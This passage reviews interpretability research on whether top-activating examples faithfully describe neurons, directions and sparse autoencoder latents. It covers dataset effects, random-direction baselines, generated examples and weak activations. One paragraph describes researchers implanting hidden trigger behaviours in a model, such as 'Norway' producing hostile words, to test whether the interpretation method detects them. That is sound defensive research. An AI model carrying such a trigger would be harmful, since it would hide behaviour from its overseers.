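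In another experiment, they moved activations part of the way towards a centroid and scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. Centroids scored higher than SAE latents in most settings, with about twice the median score in Gemma. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either.

MFA handles unfamiliar inputs poorly because it assigns an activation from a rare part of the space to the best available region, even if none fits. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than MFA in every setting, but their figures for the largest MFAs show this in only two of the four layers.

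A more basic objection is that concepts combine. Twenty independent concepts need only twenty directions, but they can occur in about a million combinations, too many to give each its own region. Carter and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with atlases, which don't show how activations are built from parts. MFA reduces the problem by giving each region its own directions, so that one region can cover many combinations, but it has to relearn a concept in every region where the concept occurs.

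### What a map adds to a list of top examples

A list of top examples shows only their order along one direction. Marking them on a two-dimensional map of the whole layer's activations shows whether they are close together. If they fall into two distant groups, the direction may respond to a mixture of concepts. A single example far from the others may be an outlier, such as a mislabelled photograph, or the only sign of a rare concept. The projection could produce either pattern, so the next step is to compare the full activation vectors.

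Even when groups are clearly separate in the full space, the separation may not affect the model's output. In this section's opening example, the apple and the pitch differ mainly in the third number, and later layers might not use that number at all. Testing this requires changing the input or the activation and checking whether the output changes, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

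## Does the shared pattern come from the direction or from the dataset?

If a direction's top-activating examples share one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another, the themes may come from the datasets more than from the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021, after it undermined their own initial interpretations of neurons in BERT.

### One neuron, three themes

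Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. Two corpora came from Wikipedia, one from the question-and-answer website Quora, and one from online novels. BERT places a marker token at the start of each sentence, and they used the last layer's vector for that token to represent the sentence. They ranked the sentences within each corpus separately. The lists for neuron 221 had three different themes.

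| Corpus | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Events introduced by a date, such as "On 16 June 2006" |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had read only one of these lists could easily have been confident about the neuron's meaning.

To find out how typical this was, the researchers had two annotators read each set of ten sentences and record any pattern. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

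| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Strongest for 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets rarely had one that both people noticed. But neurons showed patterns no more often than random directions did, and the patterns changed with the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. If about 80% of lists have a pattern, a neuron would have patterns in about 3.2 of its four lists on average, so most of those lists introduced a new one.

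Some of the 2.5 distinct patterns may come from annotators noticing different things in similar lists. To check this, the same annotators could count the distinct patterns they find across four separate samples from one corpus.

### Random directions in other networks

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random directions look as meaningful as neurons in two networks, one that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. In the digit network, the strongest images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The evidence was a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. They also warned that such pictures cover only part of the possible inputs and don't explain how the network behaves on the rest.

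Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested the same idea by counting the neurons that matched a labelled concept. For each of 256 neurons in an AlexNet layer, they marked the parts of images where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with the parts that people had labelled with a concept such as "head", and divided the overlap by the combined area. If the marked and labelled areas are 100 pixels each and share 20, the score is 20/180, or 0.11. They counted a neuron as a detector if its best score for any concept was above 0.04.

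They then rotated the layer's axes at random, which keeps all the information in the layer but replaces each neuron with a random direction. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the neurons matched many more concepts than the random directions did. For a few concepts, such as heads, the strongest patches for a rotated direction still looked very consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than the neuron's. This helps reconcile the two studies, because a random direction's top ten patches can look convincing even when it matches the concept poorly on the rest of the dataset.

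The result for AlexNet may not apply to BERT. The "neurons" in the BERT study are the axes of a layer's output, which may be arbitrary. If so, we should expect neurons and random directions to do equally well.

In a more recent test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their vectors fixed at random values. In one version, the vectors that determine which inputs activate each latent stayed random, and training could change only the cut-offs and the vectors that rebuild the activation. A language model described each latent from up to 15 top-activating texts, and another model used the description to pick out the activating texts from a balanced set of 100. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. About 30% of the random latents scored above 0.7, while the average for an ordinary SAE was 0.90. Random directions in a language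 model can therefore have themes that people or models can describe, but much less reliably than trained latents do.

Another version, whose rebuilding vectors had to stay close to their random starting values, scored 0.88, almost as high as the ordinary SAE. This is weaker evidence about random directions than it appears, because the vectors that determine which inputs activate a latent were free to learn, and even the restricted vectors needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting values. For example, 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction meets that limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a related problem with the scores, which can be similar for trained and untrained language models.

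### Why a theme can appear without a matching direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the changing themes to three sources: the corpora, the arrangement of BERT's activation space, and the annotators.

The corpora occupy separate regions of the space. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, and a UMAP plot showed the four corpora as distinct clusters. The most strongly activating sentences from two corpora can therefore score equally high along a direction and still be far apart in the full space, like the apple and the football pitch in the previous section. We therefore have no reason to expect them to be about the same thing.

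This explains why themes differ between corpora, but not why each list has a theme at all. The reason is that sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content, and they also have similar activations along every direction. For a direction v of length 1 and any two activation vectors a and b,

|v · a − v · b| ≤ the distance between a and b

Suppose the strongest sentence has an activation of 5 and nine similar sentences lie within 0.5 of it. All nine must have activations of at least 4.5, whatever v is. If no other sentence reaches 4.5, these ten are the top ten, and they share a theme even if v is random.

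Sentences with unusual vectors make this worse because they rank near the top for many directions. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest on average from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 neurons. A question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Several neurons had lists full of nested quotation marks, which also appear in neuron 221's questions about songs, so the song theme is weak evidence about neuron 221 in particular. The problem remained after the researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences and then 10%, so unusual sentences aren't the whole explanation.

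Annotators also see patterns that others don't. One of the six recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and another recorded 0.56. The 14% figure for random sets counts only patterns that both annotators who read the set noticed. The table implies that a single annotator found a pattern in about 33% of the random sets, which is a better guide to how often a researcher working alone would find a pattern in ten unrelated sentences.

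### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an activation space can represent a concept, such as mathematics:

- **A global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. Moving along it would lead to more mathematics among both Quora questions and sentences from novels.
- **A dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset lies. The Quora questions would become more mathematical along it, but the novels would not.
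- **A local concept** forms a cluster but has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, and there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

All three can produce ten top examples about mathematics. For a local concept, this only requires the cluster to lie far enough along the direction being examined.

A researcher can also make the opposite error and miss global concepts that a direction represents, because they aren't apparent in its top examples. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the direction. If a direction combines ten global concepts, each of its top ten sentences could reflect a different one, and the set would appear to have no pattern.

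### The locality score

To test whether the annotated patterns came from local clusters, the researchers calculated a locality score. They took each of a direction's top ten sentences and recorded its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They also recorded the dot products between pairs of the top ten. They made a histogram of each set of numbers and divided the overlap by the combined area:

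locality = sum of the smaller count in each bin / sum of the larger count in each bin

For example, histograms with counts (4, 4, 2) and (0, 4, 6) have a score of (0 + 4 + 2) / (4 + 4 + 6) = 0.43. A score near 1 means the top sentences are about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours, as we would expect if they came from one cluster.

The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in all four corpora, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two.

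Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. The difference between the two scores suggests that local geometry contributes, but "primarily" is harder to justify when both are so close to zero. The bins may partly explain the low scores, because small samples overlap less in narrow bins, so the absolute values are difficult to interpret.

The researchers also acknowledge that matching neighbourhoods can't show whether a concept is local or global, because global concepts can form tight groups too. They argue that if a direction's meaning changes between datasets, at least that direction's pattern can't come from a global concept, but this assumes that the direction has only one global concept. If a direction had global concepts for both songs and dates, its top examples could be about songs in a corpus with many questions about songs and about dates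 in a history corpus, and the change of theme would be a sign of polysemanticity.

### Evidence that some directions are global

The same study contains good evidence for global directions. The researchers sorted each corpus into five equal groups by activation along a neuron and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They called a neuron–token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five different numbers in random order are monotonic with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%.

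In any one corpus, between 23% and 30% of pairs were monotonic, and 1.9% were monotonic in all four. The chance rate is 1.7% for a single corpus and would be about one in 13 million for four independent corpora.

That baseline is too low, because trends within each corpus are already far more common than chance. Multiplying the four observed rates gives a stricter baseline of 0.5%, which 1.9% still exceeds. The signs of the trends are stronger evidence. The token became more common in every corpus in 0.8% of pairs, and less common in every corpus in another 0.8%. So about 84% of the pairs that were monotonic in all four corpora had the same trend in each, whereas unrelated trends would agree only one time in eight.

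Some directions in BERT therefore track the same thing across very different texts. But the tokens with the most such trends were the quotation mark and common words like "can", "is", "are" and "was". Of the top twenty tokens, only "god" suggests a topic. These directions may represent grammar or style, which would be hard to recognise from ten sentences because nearly all English sentences contain such words. Most trends did not hold across all four corpora, as we would expect from dataset-level concepts.

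### SAE latents and newer models

The BERT results may not carry over to the SAE latents that researchers now usually interpret. The study used the last layer of one model and represented each sentence as a single vector, which has to combine everything in the sentence. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the problem occurs there too. SAE latents also avoid one source of error, because a latent may have no activating examples in a corpus that lacks its concept, whereas a neuron or random direction has a top ten in every corpus.

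Some evidence suggests that the meanings of latents can hold beyond a single dataset. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that some latents from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts. One latent responded both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to actual vulnerabilities in code. Text and images differ much more than Quora and Wikipedia do, but the researchers call these observations very preliminary.

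*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checks one latent in Llama 3.1 8B against two corpora. The latent seemed to detect unsupported statements in a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, and its top examples in the SAE's training corpus fitted the same description. GPT-5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on 24 held-out cases, with a correlation of 0.67. All 24 cases came from the dataset of answers, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the description predicts activations in the training corpus.

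In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested many more latents, in Gemma 3 27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The Serbian sentences were in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. People write Serbian in either one, and software can convert between them without changing a word, which makes the language useful for this test. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose automated descriptions were about meaning. Karne then measured how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

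| Version | Inactive, layer 16 | Inactive, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, a latent described as "political leaders" was active on a sentence about Hu, the Chinese leader, in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The descriptions did not indicate such gaps. Karne suggests that latents work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. This fits the order of the results but remains a hypothesis.

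Two features of the design make the gaps look larger. Karne selected the latents for being active in English and Russian, so we should expect them to do better in those languages. He also recorded activations only at the last token, so a latent that was active only earlier in a Serbian sentence counted as inactive. But the selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, because he didn't use Serbian text in either alphabet to select the latents.

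Even in the worst case, about 65% of the latents' responses carried over. This problem is milder than neuron 221's. The descriptions mostly name the right concept but leave out cases where the latent doesn't respond to it.

### Choosing a dataset

The labels given to neurons in image networks can also depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier, once with each of two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other differences were harmless, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

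The researchers found that a neuron's score for the other dataset's label was usually too low to count as a match, though some neurons may respond to both concepts. Some labels were also weak to begin with. The score for "pool table" was 0.069, not far above the usual cut-off of 0.04.

They also trained a concept vector for each of 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own datasets, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. Many different directions can separate the same images, and which one training finds depends on what else is in the pictures. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

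Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with neuron 221 immediately. But a theme that doesn't hold in a second corpus isn't necessarily wrong, because that corpus may not contain the concept. Puri and colleagues traced some poor descriptions of SAE latents to this cause. One latent seemed to represent line breaks, which their preprocessing had removed from the text.

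Another option is to pool the corpora into one broad corpus. This makes a missing concept less likely, but it can hide cases where the corpora show different patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten sentences from pairs of corpora, the activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would leave out the second corpus entirely. It is therefore better to keep separate lists and show the activations beside them.

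Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing data similar to the network's training data. This should show what a direction usually responds to in the situations the network learned from. For most language models, however, such data would be mostly English, which would hide the gaps that Karne found. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages, but has not tested whether this improves the descriptions.

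### Generating inputs from the direction

A generator can produce an example that no corpus contains, but for language models it is hard to generate readable text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by optimising an input vector without requiring it to match a word. For 924 BERT neurons, the average activation was 42.5 with the optimised vector and 1.3 with the best single word in BERT's vocabulary.

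They conclude that words alone can't give a faithful interpretation of a neuron. But the optimised vectors were unlike any word, with an average cosine similarity to the nearest word of 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". BERT never receives such vectors in normal use, so the extra activation may have little to do with the neuron's ordinary role.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write the examples instead. They call it a MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel. It starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model under study, and receives a direction v as an extra vector inserted into its own activations. It writes a text x, and the original model reads that text. The score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the original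 model's layer-42 activation at any token t:

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

The generator first trained on 8 million pairs of directions and texts, half from ordinary activations and half from SAE vectors with their top-activating examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for generating texts with high scores. The training required no labels for what the directions meant, and anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model.

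The researchers first gave it 486 activations from web text that was not in its training data and measured how closely its texts reproduced them. For this test, they subtracted the average activation from all the vectors before comparing them.

| Source of the text | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.82 |
| Natural-language autoencoder (NLA), best of 2 longer texts | 0.61 |
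| Best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| Two methods that optimise the tokens directly | 0.39 and 0.40 |
| Untrained copy of the model, best of 8 | 0.19 |

An NLA describes an activation in words and is trained to write descriptions that another model can use to rebuild the activation. The two token-optimisation methods were slow, so the researchers ran them on only 64 of the activations.

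Each doubling of the corpus raised the result of corpus search by 0.025. If this continued, which the researchers don't assume, the corpus would need about 10 billion tokens to match the MAEM's best of 8. The MAEM's advantage was smaller outside English web text. Across 21 other languages and subjects, it beat a search of a corpus from the same domain in 12, lost in 7, and showed no clear difference in 2.

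For 512 random directions, the average score was only 0.05. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the best of 50 unrelated activations would score about 0.03 by chance. So the MAEM found almost nothing that matched a random direction, whereas a ranked list always has a top ten, even for a random direction. A low score could become a useful warning sign, but 0.05 is not directly comparable with the scores for real activations. It would need to be compared with scores for meaningful directions, such as steering vectors, on the same scale.

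### Four tests of the generated texts

The researchers used the MAEM for four tasks. The first was to identify steering vectors whose meaning was already known, because the researchers had made the vectors from texts about a concept or statements expressing a persona. A language model read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten options. In the second task, the MAEM received activations from prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. Some prompts required an intermediate step, such as working out which animal a rhyme referred to. The researchers counted a success if any of the eight texts contained the missing word. The table gives success rates in per cent. J-lens is a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens.

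| Method | Steering, concepts | Steering, personas | Hinted concept | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| NLA | 92.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 81.5 |
| J-lens | 85.3 | 71.4 | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| Corpus search | 61.4 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 31.5 |

The first column is strong evidence that the choice of corpus matters. For directions with a known meaning, the most strongly activating texts in 10 million tokens of web text led to the wrong concept 39% of the time. Generated texts reduced this to 4%. The MAEM did about as well as the NLA on steering vectors. It was clearly worse at finding unstated concepts, although the NLA's outputs were about four times as long.

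For the third task, the researchers added hidden behaviours to the model. Each addition detects a trigger along one direction and adds a second direction that makes the model produce certain words. In one, "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy". For the 32 additions with ordinary words as triggers, 85% of the texts generated from the second direction contained one of the intended words, and 69% of those from the first direction named the trigger, compared with 49% for corpus search. These figures use whichever sign of each direction worked better. With both signs included, the 69% falls to 35%. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the MAEM never named it, while corpus search did so 5% of the time.

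The fourth task used 512 SAE latents. At least one of eight generated texts activated the latent in 89% of cases, and in about 30% the activation was higher than any in the corpus. Latents for lists and tables were much harder to activate than latents for topics.

Generated texts are also subject to dataset effects. The MAEM was trained on English web text and on top examples from a corpus, so it may favour similar text. When the researchers gave it activations from Greek text, a language classifier identified only 36% of its best texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the best matches from a Greek corpus. The classifier may be unreliable on short texts, but the MAEM may also have replaced Greek with a language more common in its training data.

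Its texts for a given latent were also less varied than corpus examples, probably because the reward depends only on the best match. Descriptions written from them covered 38% of the held-out passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus examples, so the corpus was still better for finding the full range of inputs that activate a latent.

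## Do the strongest activations represent the weaker ones?

Even within one dataset, a direction's top ten examples are a tiny fraction of the examples that activate it. In experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who had studied the images that most strongly activated a unit did much worse when the test images came from less extreme parts of the activation range. Weaker activations may be harder to tell apart, or the direction may respond to something else at those levels. This matters most if the weaker activations contribute much to the network's output.

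### How much of a neuron's effect falls on its strongest inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50. They set each neuron's activation to zero in turn, ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through the network, and recorded how the output changed for each image. The impact of a neuron on image x is

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)) / 2

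ΔAcc(x) is a score divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. The loss rises as the network gives less probability to the right class. ΔLoss(x) is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

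The share of the neuron's effect that falls on the strongest fraction β of the images is

share(β) = sum of |I(x)| over the strongest fraction β / sum of |I(x)| over all images

For example, suppose four images have activations of 9, 5, 2 and 1, and impacts of 4, 3, −2 and 1. Ignoring the signs, the impacts add up to 10, so the strongest quarter, which is just the first image, has a share of 40%. If all four impacts were the same size, its share would be 25%.

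The table gives the average over all the neurons. The last column divides the share of the effect by the share of the images.

| Strongest images | Share of images | Share of effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that describing only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly is not enough to understand it. MILAN, an earlier method that trains a network to write descriptions, uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match images with words, concentrates on the top 100.

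But the same figures support looking at the strongest images first. Fifteen average images would account for 0.03% of the effect, and the top 15 account for 8.6 times as much. That ratio is 10.6 in the last group of layers and only 1.8 in the first layer, so the strongest images are especially informative about later layers. The top 15 account for only 0.258% of the effect mainly because they are a small part of the 50,000 images, and a theme found in them could account for far more if the weaker images share it.

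The measure also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the right class's score by 0.1, where the score is the value before conversion into a probability. The loss then rises by 0.051 if the class had a probability of 50%, but by only 0.001 if it had a probability of 99%. The images that activate a neuron most strongly may often be clear cases that the network would get right anyway, and the measure would then understate what the neuron contributes to them.

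Setting the activation to zero can also exaggerate the importance of weak activations. If a neuron's activation never falls below 0.4, setting it to zero removes a constant 0.4, which can change the output for every image. Replacing the activation with its average, as the researchers do in a later test, would avoid this.

### Two neurons with different patterns

The strongest images can be misleading if the weaker ones show something different. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range between zero and a neuron's highest activation into eight equal bands and charted which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout the range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. A description based only on its top images would be mostly right but slightly too narrow.

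The strongest activations of neuron 136 are less representative. They come from images of snow and skiing, while dog-like animals are prominent among images that activate it less. The descriptions from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all cover only the strongest activations and omit the dogs.

The chart calls for some caution because about an eighth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so dogs would be common among the weaker activations of almost any neuron. The two themes may also be related, since ImageNet includes several sled dog breeds and a class for dog sleds. Comparing the neuron's activation on huskies with its activation on breeds that rarely appear in snow would help show whether it responds to dogs in general.

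### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. The predicted activation for image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + constant

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. It comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The researchers fit the weights to images from the whole activation range. They start with a regression that keeps most weights at zero, then build a short list by repeatedly adding the concept that most improves the prediction. They stop at ten concepts, or when another concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02. Neurons near the end of ResNet-50 needed between four and five concepts on average.

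The sum for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A simpler example is a neuron with this sum:

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

This sum predicts an activation of 2.92 for a clear photograph of a lobster, 1.77 for a flute, and 0.47 for an image with neither. The images with the strongest activations might all show lobsters and crabs, but the sum shows that wind instruments also raise the activation, by about half as much.

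The neuron may respond to hands rather than to two unrelated things. Network Dissection labelled it "hand" and MILAN labelled it "human hands". If many of the photographs show someone holding a lobster or playing an instrument, hands could be what they have in common. A weighted sum depends on the available concepts, and it can use two of them in place of a third.

On held-out images, the predictions from SigLIP's concepts had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. We should expect some improvement, because the sums use several concepts and the researchers fitted them to the whole range. In another test, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. On a scale where 0 means predicting the average activation every time and 1 means perfect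 predictions, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02. Describing the whole range helps, but it leaves most of the neuron's effect unexplained.

Neurons vary widely around these averages. In a vision transformer, some neurons had correlations above 0.9, and a single concept was enough for some of the clearest ones. For those neurons, the strongest examples probably do represent the weaker ones.

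Another approach divides the activation range into five bands and describes each separately. Oikarinen and Weng object that this gives 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in ways that are hard to follow. Their own method is easier to read but assumes that the concepts' effects add up, so it can't describe a neuron that responds to dogs only when there is snow, unless "dog in snow" is on the list of concepts.

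### Whether SAE latents are different

SAE latents avoid part of this problem because most of their activations are zero. Removing a latent where its activation is zero changes nothing, so all of its effect comes from the tokens where it is active. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 latents, at most eight of which can be active on any token.

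Weak activations can still contribute more in total than strong ones. Suppose a latent has an activation of 8 on 100 tokens and 1 on 10,000 tokens. Its activations sum to 800 on the strong tokens and 10,000 on the weak ones, so the strongest 1% of its active tokens would account for about 7% of its total contribution to the SAE's reconstruction.

Some latents are also active on nearly all tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives six examples from Llama 3.1 8B that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One of them is described as being about climate change and is active on 97% of tokens. Very little text is about climate change, so the description can't explain most of those activations.

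Kerrigan and colleagues show two latents whose meaning seems to broaden at lower activations. Their model sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. One latent's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons. The researchers describe its weaker examples as international conflict more broadly, and these include troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan, and a military operation that would follow if negotiations failed.

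The other latent's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples include mentions of space probes and *Star Trek* fans, but also "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. The researchers also count a mention of the USS Enterprise as unrelated, because that is an aircraft carrier. But the phrase is "like something from the uss enterprise", which could equally refer to the spaceship in *Star Trek*, so two people could disagree about how noisy the weak examples are.

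Some of the weak activations may result from the SAE's design. It keeps the eight largest activations for each token, whether or not eight latents clearly apply, so a latent may be active only because it ranked eighth. Other latents seem more consistent. One responds to sports statistics, and the model gives a high probability to sport at every activation level, which suggests that even the latent's weak activations mostly come from articles about sport.

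### From tennis courts to tennis balls

Generated images can show how a latent's apparent meaning changes gradually. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they adjusted the image slightly to increase the activation of one latent from the vision model DINOv3. The method aims to produce images with probability

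q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(λs(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the diffusion model would produce the image anyway, s(x) is the latent's activation, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At λ = 0 the images are ordinary ones, and as λ rises, images with high activations become more common.

The same formula can be used to choose images from a dataset. Suppose three photographs have activations of 10, 8 and 5. At λ = 0, each has a one in three chance of being chosen. At λ = 1, the chances are 88%, 12% and less than 1%. At higher λ, the strongest photograph is chosen almost every time. This is why Zhou and colleagues warn that lists of top examples can consist of just a few extreme cases.

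In the main example of a change in meaning, images with low activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. As the activation increased, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably call this a tennis-ball latent and not notice that it also activates weakly on court-like surfaces.

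This is a single illustrative case, and the way the researchers calculated s(x) may have contributed to the change. They added 0.3 times the highest activation at any position in the image to 0.7 times the average activation. If the latent has an activation of 2 at all 100 positions in an image of a court, the score is 2.0. If it has an activation of 6 at five positions on a ball and 0 at the other 95, the score is also about 2.0. A low score can come from weak activation across a large area. Real photographs of empty courts, and of balls away from courts, would show whether the latent responds to each on its own.

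### Noise, interference or a second meaning

A common defence of relying on top examples is that weak activations are mostly noise. Kerrigan and colleagues write that weak activations tend to be noisier and less important than strong ones, citing *Towards Monosemanticity* among other sources. But Ronge and colleagues quote a warning from the same work that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Both claims could be true, since a second meaning is hard to see among noisy examples.

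Suppose a neuron responds strongly to skiing and weakly to dogs. Images of dogs make up 12% of the images and have an average activation of 1.5, while other images without skiing have an average of 0. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Among the images without skiing that have activations between 1 and 2, only about 28% would show dogs. Someone looking at ten images from this range would see about three dogs and seven unrelated images, and could easily dismiss them as noise.

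Comparing averages would reveal the pattern. With 100 random photographs of dogs and 100 of other things, the difference of 1.5 would be more than ten times its standard error. The photographs should be new, not the weak examples that suggested the theme. If the theme is real, photographs that contain it should have higher activations than similar ones that don't.

Passing this test wouldn't prove that the network uses the second theme, because the weak activations could be interference from superposition. If the directions for nuclear weapons and for troops have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a text that activates the troops direction at 10 could add 2 to the activation along the nuclear weapons direction. This interference would recur in every text about troops, so it is not random, but it may serve no purpose in the network.

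The next check is therefore to remove the weak activations and look at the output. If the weak activations are noise, removing them should help the network's predictions about as often as it harms them. If neuron 136 has a second role in recognising dogs, removing them should mostly harm predictions about dogs. The shares of effect that Oikarinen and Weng report can't separate these cases, because they include only the size of each effect and not whether it is helpful or harmful. A hundred effects of size 1 with random signs add up to 100 if we ignore the signs, but usually to between −20 and 20 if we keep them. Reporting the signed effects for each part of the activation range would make the result much easier to interpret.

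Sampling evenly across the activation range, as some pipelines already do, gives a theme that appears at weaker activations a chance to be seen. It can still miss a second behaviour that is strong but rare, like the one Foote found in only about one in fifty of a neuron's examples.

### When the maximum is an artefact

The very strongest activations can be unrepresentative. Oikarinen and Weng note that people can deliberately build a network so that the inputs with the strongest activations are misleading. This can also happen by accident.

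Many language models receive a special marker token at the beginning of every text. Ronge and colleagues list eight latents in Llama 3.1 8B whose highest recorded activation occurs only on this marker, but the latents' descriptions don't mention it.

| Layer | Description, shortened | Activation on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The word "this" | 245 |
| 10 | Years and historical events | 123.5 |
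| 20 | Money and financial information | 156 |
| 20 | Weight loss and body shaping | 100.5 |
| 30 | Skincare and personal well-being | 131 |

These activations can be orders of magnitude higher than those on ordinary text. Nothing comes before the marker, so the model produces the same vector for it every time. If researchers ranked texts by the maximum activation of the money latent without excluding the marker, every text could tie at 156, and the top ten would be arbitrary.

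The latents may still represent the topics in their descriptions, even though their strongest activations are misleading. Steering the model with the money and weight-loss latents produced output consistent with the descriptions, although it seemed more erratic than with other latents.

A maximum far above a latent's usual activations can also cause problems for methods that use the maximum as a scale. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers set a latent to five times its highest activation. For the money latent this would be 780, which could be far too high if its activation on ordinary text never exceeds 10. Dividing the range into equal bands would also put all the ordinary text in the lowest band.

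*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies a likely cause. At certain tokens, often including the first, a few numbers in the activation vector become extremely large. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens and are part of how the model works, but they can distort measurements. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations.

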